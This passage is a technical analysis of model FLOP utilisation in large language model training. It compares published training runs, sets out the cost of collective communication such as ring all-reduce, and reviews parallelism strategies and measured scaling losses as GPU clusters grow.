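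Sparsity explains only part of the difference in utilisation. DeepSeek-V3 is almost as sparse as Beam, with 94% of its parameters inactive, and reached 35% utilisation. EngGPT2 is the least sparse of the four MoE models in the table, with 80% inactive, and reached only 21%. Part of the gap comes from the number format, since DeepSeek and Meta did much of their arithmetic in 8 bits and the developers of Beam and EngGPT2 did not.

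New chips probably account for some of Beam's low MFU, because MFU is measured against a chip's peak speed, which can rise without its links getting faster to match. Reflection's network gives each GPU 400 gigabits per second between racks, the same as Meta provided for the H100s that trained Llama 3.1, although Reflection's GPUs do arithmetic 2.3 times as fast. Beam's chips still did more useful work per second than any others in the table, including those in runs with twice the MFU. New chips don't explain EngGPT2's low figure, since its chip, the A100, dates from 2020 and other developers have reached more than 50% on it.

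The remaining factor is tuning, which is hard to measure from outside but clearly matters. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, on a chip generation for which some software was still immature. While moving to Blackwell, Reflection found that a standard attention program gave incorrect results with the matrix dimensions it had planned, so it changed the model's design. In another case, the program for a simple normalisation step occupied so many of each GPU's processors that the communication software had to wait for them. Replacing it cut the time per step by 10%. EngGPT2 averaged 21% utilisation but reached 31% at best, which also suggests that the same hardware and model could have done better.

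No one has trained the same model with only one of these factors changed, so how much each contributed is uncertain. Most likely, sparsity made high utilisation harder for both models, and DeepSeek recovered more of the loss through engineering and 8-bit arithmetic. Faster chips lowered Beam's utilisation further.

### Comparison with the growth of training compute

These differences are small next to the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Six years at that rate multiply compute by more than 15,000. Going from the lowest MFU in the table to the highest, from 21% to 55%, would multiply a run's compute by 2.6, equal to about seven months of growth. Even an MFU of 100% would be only 4.8 times Beam's steady rate, or slightly less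 than one year of growth.

Epoch AI came to a similar result when it broke down the growth of training compute among leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew by about 1.7× per year, training time by 1.5× and the speed of each chip by 1.4×. Epoch AI left out utilisation because the sample was small (22 models) and so was the trend (a rise of 1.1× per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2). That rise would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute.

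A rise of 1.1× per year compounds to 1.8× in six years, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1. The confidence interval includes both no change and a near-tripling. The estimates therefore fit slowly rising utilisation at least as well as constant utilisation, and they show no sign that utilisation fell as clusters grew.

Past growth in compute therefore owed little to utilisation, but a large fall in utilisation could still slow future growth. MFU can at most double or triple from its usual levels, but it can fall by any factor. If utilisation fell from 40% to 4% as a cluster grew tenfold, the extra chips would not increase the cluster's useful compute.

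### Gaps and bias in the published figures

Developers choose which figures to publish, and the companies with the strongest models seldom publish MFU. The figure for GPT-3 comes from Google, not OpenAI. Databases have the same gap. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, collected hardware data on 276 models and took utilisation from each model's original publication "where possible". When a developer publishes no utilisation figure, analysts often have to assume a typical value to estimate training compute, and such estimates cannot show whether utilisation has changed.

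Developers are also more likely to publish good results. Google published its comparison in a document that promotes its own chips, and MegaScale's high MFU was a main result of the paper that introduced the system. EngGPT2's developers instead reported utilisation because they needed it to calculate their total training compute, 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, and show that this was below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act imposes additional duties. Their account covers every stage of training, including those with utilisation below 10%. Reporting only the best stretch of pretraining would make a similar run look more efficient.

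Speed tests also make the published range look higher. In Google's comparison, NVIDIA's tests of its Megatron software reached 32–39% on up to 3,072 A100s, while MT-NLG, a model trained in full on the same type of chip, reached 30%. Google's tests of the TPU v4 reached 44–56%, and PaLM's 46% was close to the bottom of that range. Tests are usually shorter and use fewer chips, and engineers can choose a model that suits the hardware. The dense models that were trained in full reached 21–46%.

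A constant bias would raise every figure without changing the trend. A bias that changes over time would be more serious, for example if developers stopped publishing MFU once their clusters grew so large that it fell. The available figures cannot rule this out, because they end at about 32,000 chips. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A training run using even a tenth of that capacity would be well beyond the sizes for which utilisation is public.

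### Reinforcement learning

Training MFU also covers a shrinking share of the work. After pretraining, developers now put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for good attempts. Most of the chips in such a run generate the attempts and do no training. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs to generate text for every GPU that trained the model, so training MFU applied to only 16–20% of the GPUs.

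This stage ran on about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. If all of those GPUs were in use throughout, it took about 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pretraining. Training would then account for less than half of the chip time in the two stages combined, and Beam's 21% doesn't cover the rest.

FLOP utilisation is usually low when a model generates text. The model produces each text one token at a time, so a chip repeatedly reads the weights from memory and does little arithmetic with them each time. Ciarfaglia and colleagues give this as one reason utilisation stayed well below 10% in EngGPT2's final stages, along with small batches and frequent synchronisation. A developer that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning will therefore use a smaller share of its chips' peak throughput overall, even if its training MFU stays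 the same.

Generation also depends less on the network that joins the whole cluster. Reflection divided its text-generating GPUs into separate groups, each with a complete copy of the model. The GPUs within a group exchange data for every token, but the groups do not average gradients with one another. The groups mainly need occasional new weights from the training GPUs, which they pass to each other to reduce the load on the trainer. When one group fails, the operators can repair it while training continues.

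## Why communication takes a larger share as chips are added

Because published training runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of cluster size, this section calculates it for one model, changing only the number of chips. The calculation compares computing time with the time for a collective operation, which depends on known quantities: how much data the chips exchange, how fast their links are, how many chips take part and how long a message takes to start.

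### The cost of a collective operation

In the standard cost model, which *SignMuon* (2026) uses to analyse a training method with low communication needs, a message takes a fixed delay plus the time to transfer its data:

time = α + *V*/*W*

Here α is the startup delay, *V* the number of bytes and *W* the bandwidth in bytes per second. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay at about 6 microseconds per hop for large messages in NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. NCCL can reduce it to about 1 microsecond for small messages, but then reaches only 25–50% of the peak bandwidth.

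In a ring all-reduce, *n* chips each cut their list of numbers into *n* slices. In every round, each chip sends one slice to its neighbour. It takes *n* − 1 rounds to add up the slices and another *n* − 1 to distribute the sums, so the whole operation takes:

time = 2(*n* − 1) × α + 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *V*/*W*

*SHORTCUT* (Hammer, Juerss and Schmid, 2025) gives this formula and one for recursive doubling, in which chips exchange data with partners at distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Recursive doubling sends the same amount of data but needs only 2 × log₂ *n* rounds. The table assumes a delay of 6 microseconds per round.

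| Chips in the group | Data each chip sends, as a multiple of the list | Ring: rounds | Ring: total delay | Recursive doubling: rounds | Recursive doubling: total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.01 ms | 2 | 0.01 ms |
| 8 | 1.75 | 14 | 0.08 ms | 6 | 0.04 ms |
| 64 | 1.97 | 126 | 0.8 ms | 12 | 0.07 ms |
| 512 | 2.00 | 1,022 | 6.1 ms | 18 | 0.11 ms |
| 4,096 | 2.00 | 8,190 | 49 ms | 24 | 0.14 ms |

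As chips are added to the ring, the amount of data each one sends levels off at twice the size of the gradient list. Going from 64 chips to 4,096 increases that amount by less than 2%, but makes the ring's delay 65 times as long.

An all-reduce that sums one number across *n* chips takes at least 2(*n* − 1) messages, or 2(*n* − 1)/*n* per chip, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). At least *n* − 1 messages must pass before any chip can know the full sum, and each of the other *n* − 1 chips then needs at least one more message to learn it. The only way around this limit is to let the network switches do the adding, which roughly halves the traffic.

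The delay matters more when each slice is small. *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that each hop on a TPU v5e takes at least about 1 microsecond, so any message below about 45 kilobytes (kB) takes as long as one of 45 kB. For a GPU with a 6-microsecond delay and a 50 GB/s link, the equivalent size is 300 kB. Slices shrink as the ring grows, so the slices of a 10-megabyte (MB) list fall to 300 kB at 33 chips, while those of a 4.4 GB list do so only at about 14,600.

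Tree algorithms also keep the number of rounds low. Chips pass partial sums up a tree and then pass the result back down. However, *SignMuon* notes that the chips must cut the list into segments and send these in close succession. If they send the whole list in every round, the transfer time also grows with log₂ *n*. NCCL makes better use of the links by running two trees at once, arranged so that a chip that forwards data in one tree only receives it in the other.

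An all-reduce with fewer rounds is not always faster. *SpCCL* (2026) compared NCCL-style ring and tree all-reduces on a supercomputer, and the ring was faster for both 50 MB and 512 MB of data, probably because its regular pattern keeps every link busy. The wiring also affects which algorithm is faster. If the chips are physically connected in a ring, messages between distant partners pass through the chips in between and compete for the same links. When Hammer and colleagues simulated 16 GPUs connected this way, the ring algorithm was faster than recursive doubling for every message size from 1 kB to 1 GB.

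The cost model has no term for the congestion that arises when thousands of chips all send to one another at once. *Revisiting the Time Cost Model of AllReduce* (2024) lists an algorithm that needs only two rounds and sends no more data than a ring. Each chip sends every other chip the slice that the recipient is responsible for adding up, and then receives the sums. With congestion left out, the model rates this algorithm as the best choice at any size.

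### A 70-billion-parameter example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on H100s. Each complete copy of the model, or replica, occupies 32 chips, and each chip can send 50 GB per second over the network. Each training step processes 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. Each chip computes at about 495 trillion FLOP/s, half its peak speed.

At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 140 GB, so each chip in a replica holds about 4.4 GB of them. Each chip averages its gradients with those on the chips that hold the same part of the model in the other replicas. To do this, it sends almost twice 4.4 GB, which at 50 GB/s takes 2 × 4.375 ÷ 50, or about 0.18 seconds. The computation for a step is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 4.2 million tokens = 1.76 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the time it takes depends on how many chips share the work.

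| | 2,048 chips | 16,384 chips, same batch | 16,384 chips, batch 8 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 64 | 512 | 512 |
| Tokens per replica | 65,536 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Computation | 1.74 s | 0.22 s | 1.74 s |
| Gradient exchange | 0.172 s | 0.175 s | 0.175 s |
| Exchange relative to computation | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Adding chips while keeping the batch fixed is an example of strong scaling. The total work per step stays the same, so each chip does less. In weak scaling, the work per chip stays the same and the batch grows with the cluster.

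The overhead grows mainly because the work per chip shrinks. With a fixed batch, the gradient exchange takes almost the same time on both clusters, but the computation takes an eighth as long on the larger one. Across the whole cluster, the arithmetic per step is unchanged, while gradient traffic rises from 18 to 143 terabytes because eight times as many replicas exchange gradients. The delay contributes little, adding only 6 milliseconds even with 512 replicas in a ring.

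If none of the exchange overlaps with computation, a step takes 1.91 seconds on 2,048 chips and 0.39 seconds on 16,384, so eight times the chips make training 4.9 times as fast. The chips can overlap the exchange only with the backward pass, which produces the gradients and takes two thirds of the computing time. On the larger cluster, the backward pass takes 0.145 seconds. Even with perfect overlap, the exchange would therefore add 0.03 seconds to each step there, and eight times the chips would make training 7 times as fast.

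Overlap also makes the delay more important. To start exchanging gradients before the backward pass ends, the chips must send them in several parts, and each part incurs the full delay. With 20 parts and 512 replicas, the delays would total 120 milliseconds for a ring and 2 milliseconds for recursive doubling.

In weak scaling, the exchange stays near a tenth of the computing time as the developer adds replicas, as long as the delay stays small. The developer can't rely on weak scaling indefinitely, because larger batches eventually save few training steps. Weak scaling can also lose efficiency if the exchanges are small and frequent. When Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sharded data parallelism and two sequences per GPU, they could no longer hide all the communication behind computation beyond 128 GPUs.

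The delay term explains this result. Sharded data parallelism gathers the weights layer by layer, and NCCL offered only ring algorithms for all-gathers. In Fernandez and colleagues' benchmarks, the bandwidth of all-gathers dropped as servers were added, while that of all-reduces, which could use trees, dropped much less. One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model is roughly 400 MB. Divided among 2,048 GPUs, that is about 200 kB each, and below 300 kB the delay is longer than the transfer.

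### What the other kinds of parallelism cost

Chips exchange either quantities the size of the model, such as weights and gradients, or activations, whose size depends on the number of tokens. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, calculate both from the model's dimensions. The size of the gradients is the number of parameters times the bytes per value, and the size of the activations between two layers is the number of tokens times the model's width times the bytes per value. When a developer adds replicas but keeps the batch fixed, each replica processes fewer tokens, so it sends fewer activations but just as many gradients.

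**Tensor parallelism** requires chips to send each other activations. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) calculate that each chip communicates 8*sh*(*t* − 1)/*t* values per layer for every micro-batch. Here *s* is the number of tokens in the micro-batch, *h* is the model's width and *t* is the number of chips that share each layer. The factor of 8 comes from four all-reduces per layer, in each of which a chip sends almost 2*sh* values.

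Suppose the model in the example has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and each replica divides it into 4 pipeline stages with 8-way tensor parallelism. Each 4,096-token sequence then causes 470 MB of traffic per chip per layer. *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of notes on the same textbook, puts each H100's bandwidth within its server at 450 GB/s, so the traffic takes about 1.0 millisecond, or 19% of the 5.4 milliseconds of computation. Adding replicas does not change that share, because traffic and computation both depend on the number of tokens. Increasing tensor parallelism raises it, because each chip computes less but sends slightly more.

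**Pipeline parallelism** sends little data but leaves each chip idle for (*p* − 1)/*m* of its computing time, where *p* is the number of stages and *m* the number of micro-batches. If the batch size is fixed, the idle time grows with the cluster because each replica receives fewer micro-batches. In the example, with one sequence per micro-batch, a replica has 16 micro-batches per step on 2,048 chips and only 2 on 16,384. The idle time rises from 3/16, or 19%, of computing time to 3/2, or 150%. On the larger cluster, idle time would add 0.33 seconds to each step, almost twice as much as the gradient exchange. Giving each chip several separate groups of layers divides the idle time by the number of groups but multiplies the traffic between stages by the same number.

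**Sharded data parallelism** sends 1.5 times as much data as plain data parallelism, but JAX's chapter calculates the same limit for both. The extra all-gather happens during the forward pass, when plain data parallelism sends nothing, so the chips also have 1.5 times as much computation to overlap with communication. With several micro-batches, however, each transfer can overlap with only one micro-batch's computation.

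Expert parallelism limits how much each chip sends. If the router picks *k* experts per token, a chip sends at most *k* copies of each of its tokens, however many chips are in the group. Fan and colleagues contrast this with tensor parallelism, where traffic per chip is proportional to *t* − 1 if each chip contributes a fixed number of tokens to a group of *t* chips. Expert-parallel groups can therefore be much larger than tensor-parallel groups.

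Distance can still make an all-to-all slower. TPUs are wired as a grid, so a token's data passes through the chips between sender and receiver. In the formula from *How To Scale Your Model*, doubling the length of the grid's longest side doubles the time for an all-to-all, even if each chip sends the same amount of data.

### When a transfer can hide behind a multiplication

Sharded training can hide the all-gather of a weight matrix if it takes no longer than the multiplication that runs at the same time. Fan and colleagues, who analyse this for the experts of an MoE model, compare the two times for a matrix of *h* × *h′* weights:

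- Multiplying *s* tokens by the matrix takes 2*shh′* FLOP. At an actual speed of *F* FLOP/s, this takes 2*shh′*/*F* seconds.
- If *r* chips each store an equal part of the matrix, a chip already has 1/*r* of it and must receive the rest. At *b* bytes per weight and a bandwidth of *W*, this takes *b*(1 − 1/*r*)*hh′*/*W* seconds.

Dividing one by the other gives:

multiplication time ÷ all-gather time = 2*sW* ÷ (*b*(1 − 1/*r*)*F*)

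The matrix size *hh′* cancels out because a matrix with four times as many weights takes four times as long both to send and to multiply. The ratio of the two times depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each weight it receives, which is 2 FLOP per token. More tokens give the chip more work per weight. More bandwidth shortens the transfer, while a faster chip finishes the multiplication sooner and leaves less time for the transfer.

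With two bytes per weight and a large group, the ratio is *sW*/*F*, so the transfer can finish during the multiplication if *s* is greater than *F*/*W*. For an H100 at half its peak speed, *F*/*W* is about 9,900 tokens over a 50 GB/s network link and 1,100 over the links inside a server. JAX's chapter derives the same condition for TPUs. A TPU v5p at full speed needs about 2,550 tokens per chip if it uses one of its three network axes and 850 if it uses all three. At 850 tokens per chip, a pod of 8,960 chips needs a batch of about 7.6 million tokens.

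The gradient exchange in the 70-billion-parameter example follows the same rule, except that *s* is the number of tokens per replica, because the 32 chips of a replica share both the computation and the gradients. Each replica needs 9,900 tokens for the backward pass to last as long as the exchange. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens, each replica has 65,536 tokens when the run uses 2,048 chips, but only 8,192 when it uses 16,384. The exchange begins to take longer than the backward pass at about 420 replicas, or 13,600 chips.

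Faster chips would not raise the total computing speed at which this happens. A GB300 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 when each runs at half its peak speed. With the same 50 GB/s network link, a replica would need about 22,500 tokens, and the limit would come at about 6,000 GB300s instead of 13,600 H100s, at the same total speed. To raise the limit, the developer would need more bandwidth, a larger batch or more chips per replica.

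For MoE models, only the tokens that reach a given expert count towards *s*. If a group of *G* chips holds all *E* experts and each token uses *k* of them, each expert receives *Gk*/*E* times as many tokens as a single chip contributes. With 64 chips, 256 experts and 8 experts per token, that is twice as many. Doubling the number of experts to 512 halves both the tokens per expert and the time available to hide each transfer, which is one way sparsity lowers utilisation.

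Even when the condition holds, some communication may remain exposed. Fan and colleagues' formula leaves out startup delays and congestion. *F* also depends on the shape of the matrices, since small multiplications run less efficiently.

### Why engineers combine several methods

A matrix multiplication can be pictured as a block whose three side lengths are the number of tokens and the input and output widths of the weight matrix. The block's volume represents the amount of arithmetic, and its faces represent the input, weight and output data. Splitting the work among chips cuts the block into pieces, and each chip exchanges an amount of data roughly proportional to the surface area of its piece.

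Cutting in only one direction produces thin slabs with a large surface for their volume. Data parallelism does this along the token dimension, so each chip must still exchange gradients for the whole matrix. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that total traffic is smallest when the pieces are cubes, which requires cuts in all three directions. If a cluster grows eightfold with a fixed batch and the cuts run in one direction, the ratio of communication to computation also grows eightfold. Combining methods slows this growth, but the ratio still becomes 2.8 times as large with the best cuts in two directions and doubles with the best cuts in three.

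JAX's chapter analyses splitting the work in two directions, using sharded data parallelism to split the tokens and tensor parallelism to split one of the matrix's widths. For a large model on TPU v5p chips, the combination reduces the required batch from 850 tokens per chip to about 100. In one exercise, a 13-billion-parameter model trains on 4,096 chips with a batch of 3 million tokens, or about 730 per chip. That is too few for sharded data parallelism alone, but enough for the combination, which needs 235 per chip for this model. The chapter suggests splitting the tokens about 1,024 ways and each layer 4 ways.

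Narayanan and colleagues compared sharded data parallelism alone with a combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, training a 175-billion-parameter model on A100s with a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences. They used the measured speeds to estimate how long training on 300 billion tokens would take.

| GPUs | Sharded data parallelism alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
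| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

With sharded data parallelism alone, going from 768 GPUs to 1,536 saved no time, because each GPU had half as many tokens to process but still had to receive all the weights. The comparison somewhat favours the combination of pipeline, tensor and data parallelism, since Narayanan and colleagues did not test sharded data parallelism together with tensor parallelism.

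The best combination depends on the number of tokens per chip. Fan and colleagues derive a formula for the degree of tensor parallelism that minimises communication time, ignoring delays and overlap. For a layer with an inner width of 32,768 and links that are nine times as fast inside a server as outside, the formula gives a group of about 7 chips when each chip has 8,192 tokens and about 26 when each has 512. If the batch stays fixed as the cluster grows, each chip has fewer tokens, so the best tensor-parallel group grows until it no longer fits into a server of eight GPUs.

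### When a group outgrows its high-bandwidth domain

A group of chips loses less by extending beyond its domain if the chips can combine their data before sending it out. In an all-reduce, the chips in a server can add up their partial results first, so that only the sums need to cross the network. The server's eight network links can share this traffic. *GPUs for LLMs* puts their combined bandwidth at 400 GB/s, not much less than the 450 GB/s of each GPU inside the server.

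Even so, extending tensor parallelism from one server to two substantially reduces throughput per chip. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each chip would have half as much computation per layer and slightly more data to send. Communication would rise from 19% to 46% of computing time, and throughput per chip would fall by about 19%. Hugging Face measured a 43% fall. Longer delays and smaller, less efficient multiplications probably account for much of the difference.

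The all-to-all in expert parallelism slows down more when it crosses servers, because each message carries different data and so can't be summed with others to reduce traffic. If a group of 64 chips spans eight servers and its tokens are spread evenly, seven eighths of the data must leave the server. Each H100 sends that data at 50 GB/s instead of 450 GB/s, so the exchange takes about eight times as long as it would inside a single domain. Domains of 72 GPUs avoid this slowdown for groups of up to 72.

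Delays also grow with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network that joins several buildings. Compared with the delay between GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks, 15 times between the network's larger zones and 30 times between buildings. The links between zones and between buildings can also carry only about 36% of the traffic that the GPUs could send at full speed. All links in a ring work in every round, so the slow links between servers largely determine how long the operation takes, as *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) notes. In the example, increasing the delay from 6 to 30 microseconds would bring the total delay of a 512-replica ring to 31 milliseconds, about a sixth of the time for the gradient exchange.

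*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives tensor parallelism the fastest links, followed by the splitting of long sequences, pipeline parallelism and data parallelism. Data parallelism comes last because it tolerates delays best, as Meta's engineers explained at @Scale (2024). According to Si and colleagues, tensor-parallel communication is often fully exposed, while communication for expert and pipeline parallelism is partly hidden behind computation. Data parallelism moves large volumes, but most of that traffic is hidden.

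Larger domains make the outermost exchange easier to hide because each chip has a much smaller part of the gradients to send over the slow network. According to JAX's chapter, training across several TPU v5p pods requires at least 71,360 tokens per pod to hide this exchange if the chips in a pod divide the model's gradients among themselves and exchange them with the other pods. That is only 8 tokens per chip in a pod of 8,960 chips, but it would be 8,920 per chip in a domain of 8 chips with the same network bandwidth per chip.

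When a group of GPUs is too large for its domain, engineers can still keep the most frequent exchanges inside by giving up something else, such as memory. To train on million-token sequences, Fan and colleagues had to split each sequence over 128 GPUs, but each domain had only 72. They divided the weights over 64 GPUs in each of two domains instead of over all 128, which kept the repeated weight transfers on the fast links. Each GPU therefore had to store twice as much of each divided weight matrix. Only the exchanges between different parts of a sequence crossed the slower network.

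## Measured losses as clusters grow and chips get faster

When researchers changed only the number of chips in a training job, the loss of speed per chip ranged from almost nothing to more than 60%. Most of that variation came from how much work each chip did per step and how engineers divided the work. Faster chips can also lower utilisation, even when the cluster stays the same size.

### Large losses in small training jobs

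In 2024, Fernandez and colleagues, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained models with the Llama 2 architecture and 1 to 70 billion parameters on 8 to 2,048 GPUs. Each test ran for 60 steps, and the researchers averaged speed, exposed communication and power over the last 50. All the tests used sharded data parallelism, alone or with tensor or pipeline parallelism.

A weak-scaling test trained a 7-billion-parameter model using only sharded data parallelism, with two sequences of 4,096 tokens per GPU. Throughput per GPU fell by 37% between 128 and 2,048 H100s, so 16 times as many GPUs trained the model only 10 times as fast. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, because GPUs waiting for data still draw nearly as much power as busy ones. The GPUs therefore used about 50% more energy per token.

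Most of this loss was avoidable. On 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53% and power by only 30 watts per GPU. This brought throughput per GPU back to about 96% of what sharded data parallelism alone achieved on 128 GPUs. Tensor parallelism also helped on 256 GPUs, so the loss may be somewhat more than 4% if engineers choose the best method at every size.

The losses were larger in a strong-scaling test with a fixed batch of 32 sequences, or about 131,000 tokens. MFU fell from 40% on 2 servers (16 GPUs) to less than 15% on 32 servers (256 GPUs), even though the researchers chose the best combination of methods for each size. With 16 times as many GPUs, the larger cluster was therefore at most 6 times as fast. When they repeated the test on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, with models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, MFU fell by more than 30%.

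### Small losses in large training jobs

In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) found much smaller losses. Their article for the research firm SemiAnalysis uses results from NVIDIA's own H100 cluster and benchmark software. For Llama 3 405B, MFU stayed at about 54% from 576 to 2,304 GPUs. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it fell from 54.5% on 64 GPUs to 53.7% on 2,048, a scaling efficiency of 98.5%. The larger clusters only added replicas of the 70-billion-parameter model, each with the same share of the batch and the same mix of tensor, pipeline and sequence splitting.

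Fan and colleagues tested larger clusters in 2026, using an internal NVIDIA MoE model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 130 billion are active. With one sequence of 8,192 tokens per GPU, going from 4,096 to 12,288 GB300s reduced speed per GPU from 1,079 to 1,060 TFLOP/s, a scaling efficiency of 98.2%. With a fixed batch of 12,288 sequences, going from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs reduced speed per GPU from 1,156 to 1,060 TFLOP/s, an efficiency of 91.7%. The 6,144-GPU cluster was probably faster per GPU because each GPU processed two sequences per step, which spread once-per-step work such as gradient averaging and the optimizer's update over more computation.

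Both results come from throughput tests. Meta's pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B gives a comparison from the training of a finished model:

| GPUs (H100) | Sequence length | Replicas | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 tokens | 64 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 tokens | 128 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 tokens | 8 | 380 | 38% |

The batch was about 16 million tokens in all three configurations. Doubling the number of GPUs lowered the speed of each GPU by 7%, close to the 8% in Fan and colleagues' fixed-batch test. Meta attributes the drop to the smaller batch per replica, which fell from 32 sequences to 16. This left fewer micro-batches in each 16-stage pipeline, so much of the 7% may have been idle time, which faster links would not have removed.

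The long sequences reduced speed by another 5% because Meta had to split each one across 16 groups of GPUs. But Fernandez and colleagues found that longer sequences raised utilisation as long as they fitted in each GPU's memory, because the GPUs did more arithmetic for the same amount of communication.

### Work per chip

A third test of a 7-billion-parameter model helps explain the disagreement. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper about Portuguese language models, reports a scaling efficiency of 87.3% from 16 to 256 GPUs, compared with less than 38% over the same range in Fernandez and colleagues' fixed-batch test. The main difference was the batch size. On 16 GPUs, Tucano's developers processed about 55,500 tokens per second and needed 75.55 seconds per step, which implies a batch of 4.2 million tokens. If they used the same batch on 256 GPUs, each GPU had 32 times as much work per step as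 in Fernandez and colleagues' test.

The next table gives estimates of each chip's arithmetic per step on the larger cluster, assuming 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The cluster doubled in some tests and grew 16-fold in others, so the last column gives the average loss per doubling.

| Model | Chips | Batch | Trillion FLOP per chip per step | Total loss of speed per chip | Average loss per doubling |
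|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 7B | 16 to 256 | Fixed, 0.13 million tokens | 22 | At least 63% | At least 22% |
| Llama 2 design, 7B, sharded data parallelism only | 128 to 2,048 | Grows to 17 million | 340 | 37% | 11% |
| Tucano 2, 7B | 16 to 256 | Probably fixed, 4.2 million | 690 | 13% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 to 16,384 | Fixed, 16 million | 2,500 | 7% | 7% |
| NVIDIA's 2T MoE model | 6,144 to 12,288 | Fixed, 101 million | 6,400 | 8% | 8% |
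| NVIDIA's 2T MoE model | 4,096 to 12,288 | Grows to 101 million | 6,400 | 2% | 1% |

The largest loss occurred where each chip had the least work. An H100 running at 400 TFLOP/s finishes 22 trillion FLOP in about 0.05 seconds, but averaging the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model between servers takes about 0.07 seconds, even if all eight network links of each server share the traffic. Because the averaging takes longer than the computation, no choice of methods could have kept those GPUs busy.

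Work per chip only partly explains the losses. With a fixed batch, the two large models lost more per doubling than Tucano's did, although their chips did several times as much arithmetic per step. Large models need more chips per replica, which adds pipeline stages or exchanges between experts. Fernandez and colleagues also found that utilisation fell as they made the model larger, because communication grew along with the arithmetic. Size alone therefore doesn't make a model easier to scale, but a large model scales well if the batch is large enough to keep all its replicas busy.

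### Software and networks

Losses on identical hardware can be small or large depending on the software. Fan and colleagues compared their training software with Megatron-FSDP, another NVIDIA program for sharded data parallelism, on 256 to 1,024 GB300s. They used a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an MoE model. Their software kept 98.2% of its speed per GPU as the cluster grew fourfold, while Megatron-FSDP kept 79.3%. Computing time changed by less than 2% in both cases.

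With Megatron-FSDP, exposed time for gathering weights in the backward pass rose from 0.34 to 1.26 seconds per step. On 512 GPUs it varied between 0.39 and 0.93 seconds between steps, almost entirely because of waiting for the last GPU in a group to start, so more bandwidth would not have fixed it. Fan and colleagues were comparing their own product with Megatron-FSDP, which a specialist might have tuned better, but the comparison shows that a 20% loss is not necessarily caused by the hardware.

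Networks also differ between clusters that use the same GPU. Patel and Nishball write that one of Google's older H100 cloud services had an MFU 10% below the market average for models of about 70 billion parameters and 15–20% below it for a small MoE model. The position of a job's GPUs within a cluster also affects its speed. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler at ByteDance that assigns GPUs to a job according to the physical layout of the network. It sped up a production run on more than 9,600 GPUs by 10.6%.

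Slow network links can cause far larger losses. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) combines measurements on up to 64 GPUs with a network simulator to project the training of GPT-3 on up to about 8,000 GPUs. With links of 100 gigabits per second, a quarter of what Meta provided for each GPU in the Llama 3.1 run, strong scaling fell short of the ideal by a factor of up to 9.7. Faster links improved scaling by a factor of up to 4.2. These projections apply to clusters with much slower networks than frontier developers use.

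### Which results apply to frontier runs

Frontier developers train models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, combine several kinds of parallelism and use batches of millions of tokens. The tests by Patel and Nishball and by Fan and colleagues match these conditions much better than Fernandez and colleagues' test of a 7-billion-parameter model with sharded data parallelism alone. Fernandez and colleagues chose that setup because the developers of several smaller open models, including OLMo and IBM's Granite, had used it. Their results are a warning for such projects and show what happens when a developer adds chips without changing the method or enlarging the batch.

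The batch size in Fan and colleagues' tests favoured scaling. On 12,288 GPUs, it was 101 million tokens, well above the 4–60 million that Hugging Face gives as usual. A developer who considered 16 million tokens the largest useful batch could give each GPU only about a sixth as much work. The 98.2% therefore applies to developers who can keep enlarging the batch, and the 91.7% is a better guide for those who cannot.

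Benchmarks also leave out much of what happens in a full training run. Llama 3 405B had an MFU of 54% in the test on 2,304 H100s and 41% when Meta trained it on 16,384, with a similar mix of parallelism. Cluster size, the network and the software may each account for part of that gap. Patel and Nishball found that software updates alone raised the MFU of a GPT-3 benchmark on 128 H100s from 34% to 54% during 2024. Short tests also avoid most of the failures and slow restarts that reduce useful training time in a run lasting weeks.

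### Faster chips

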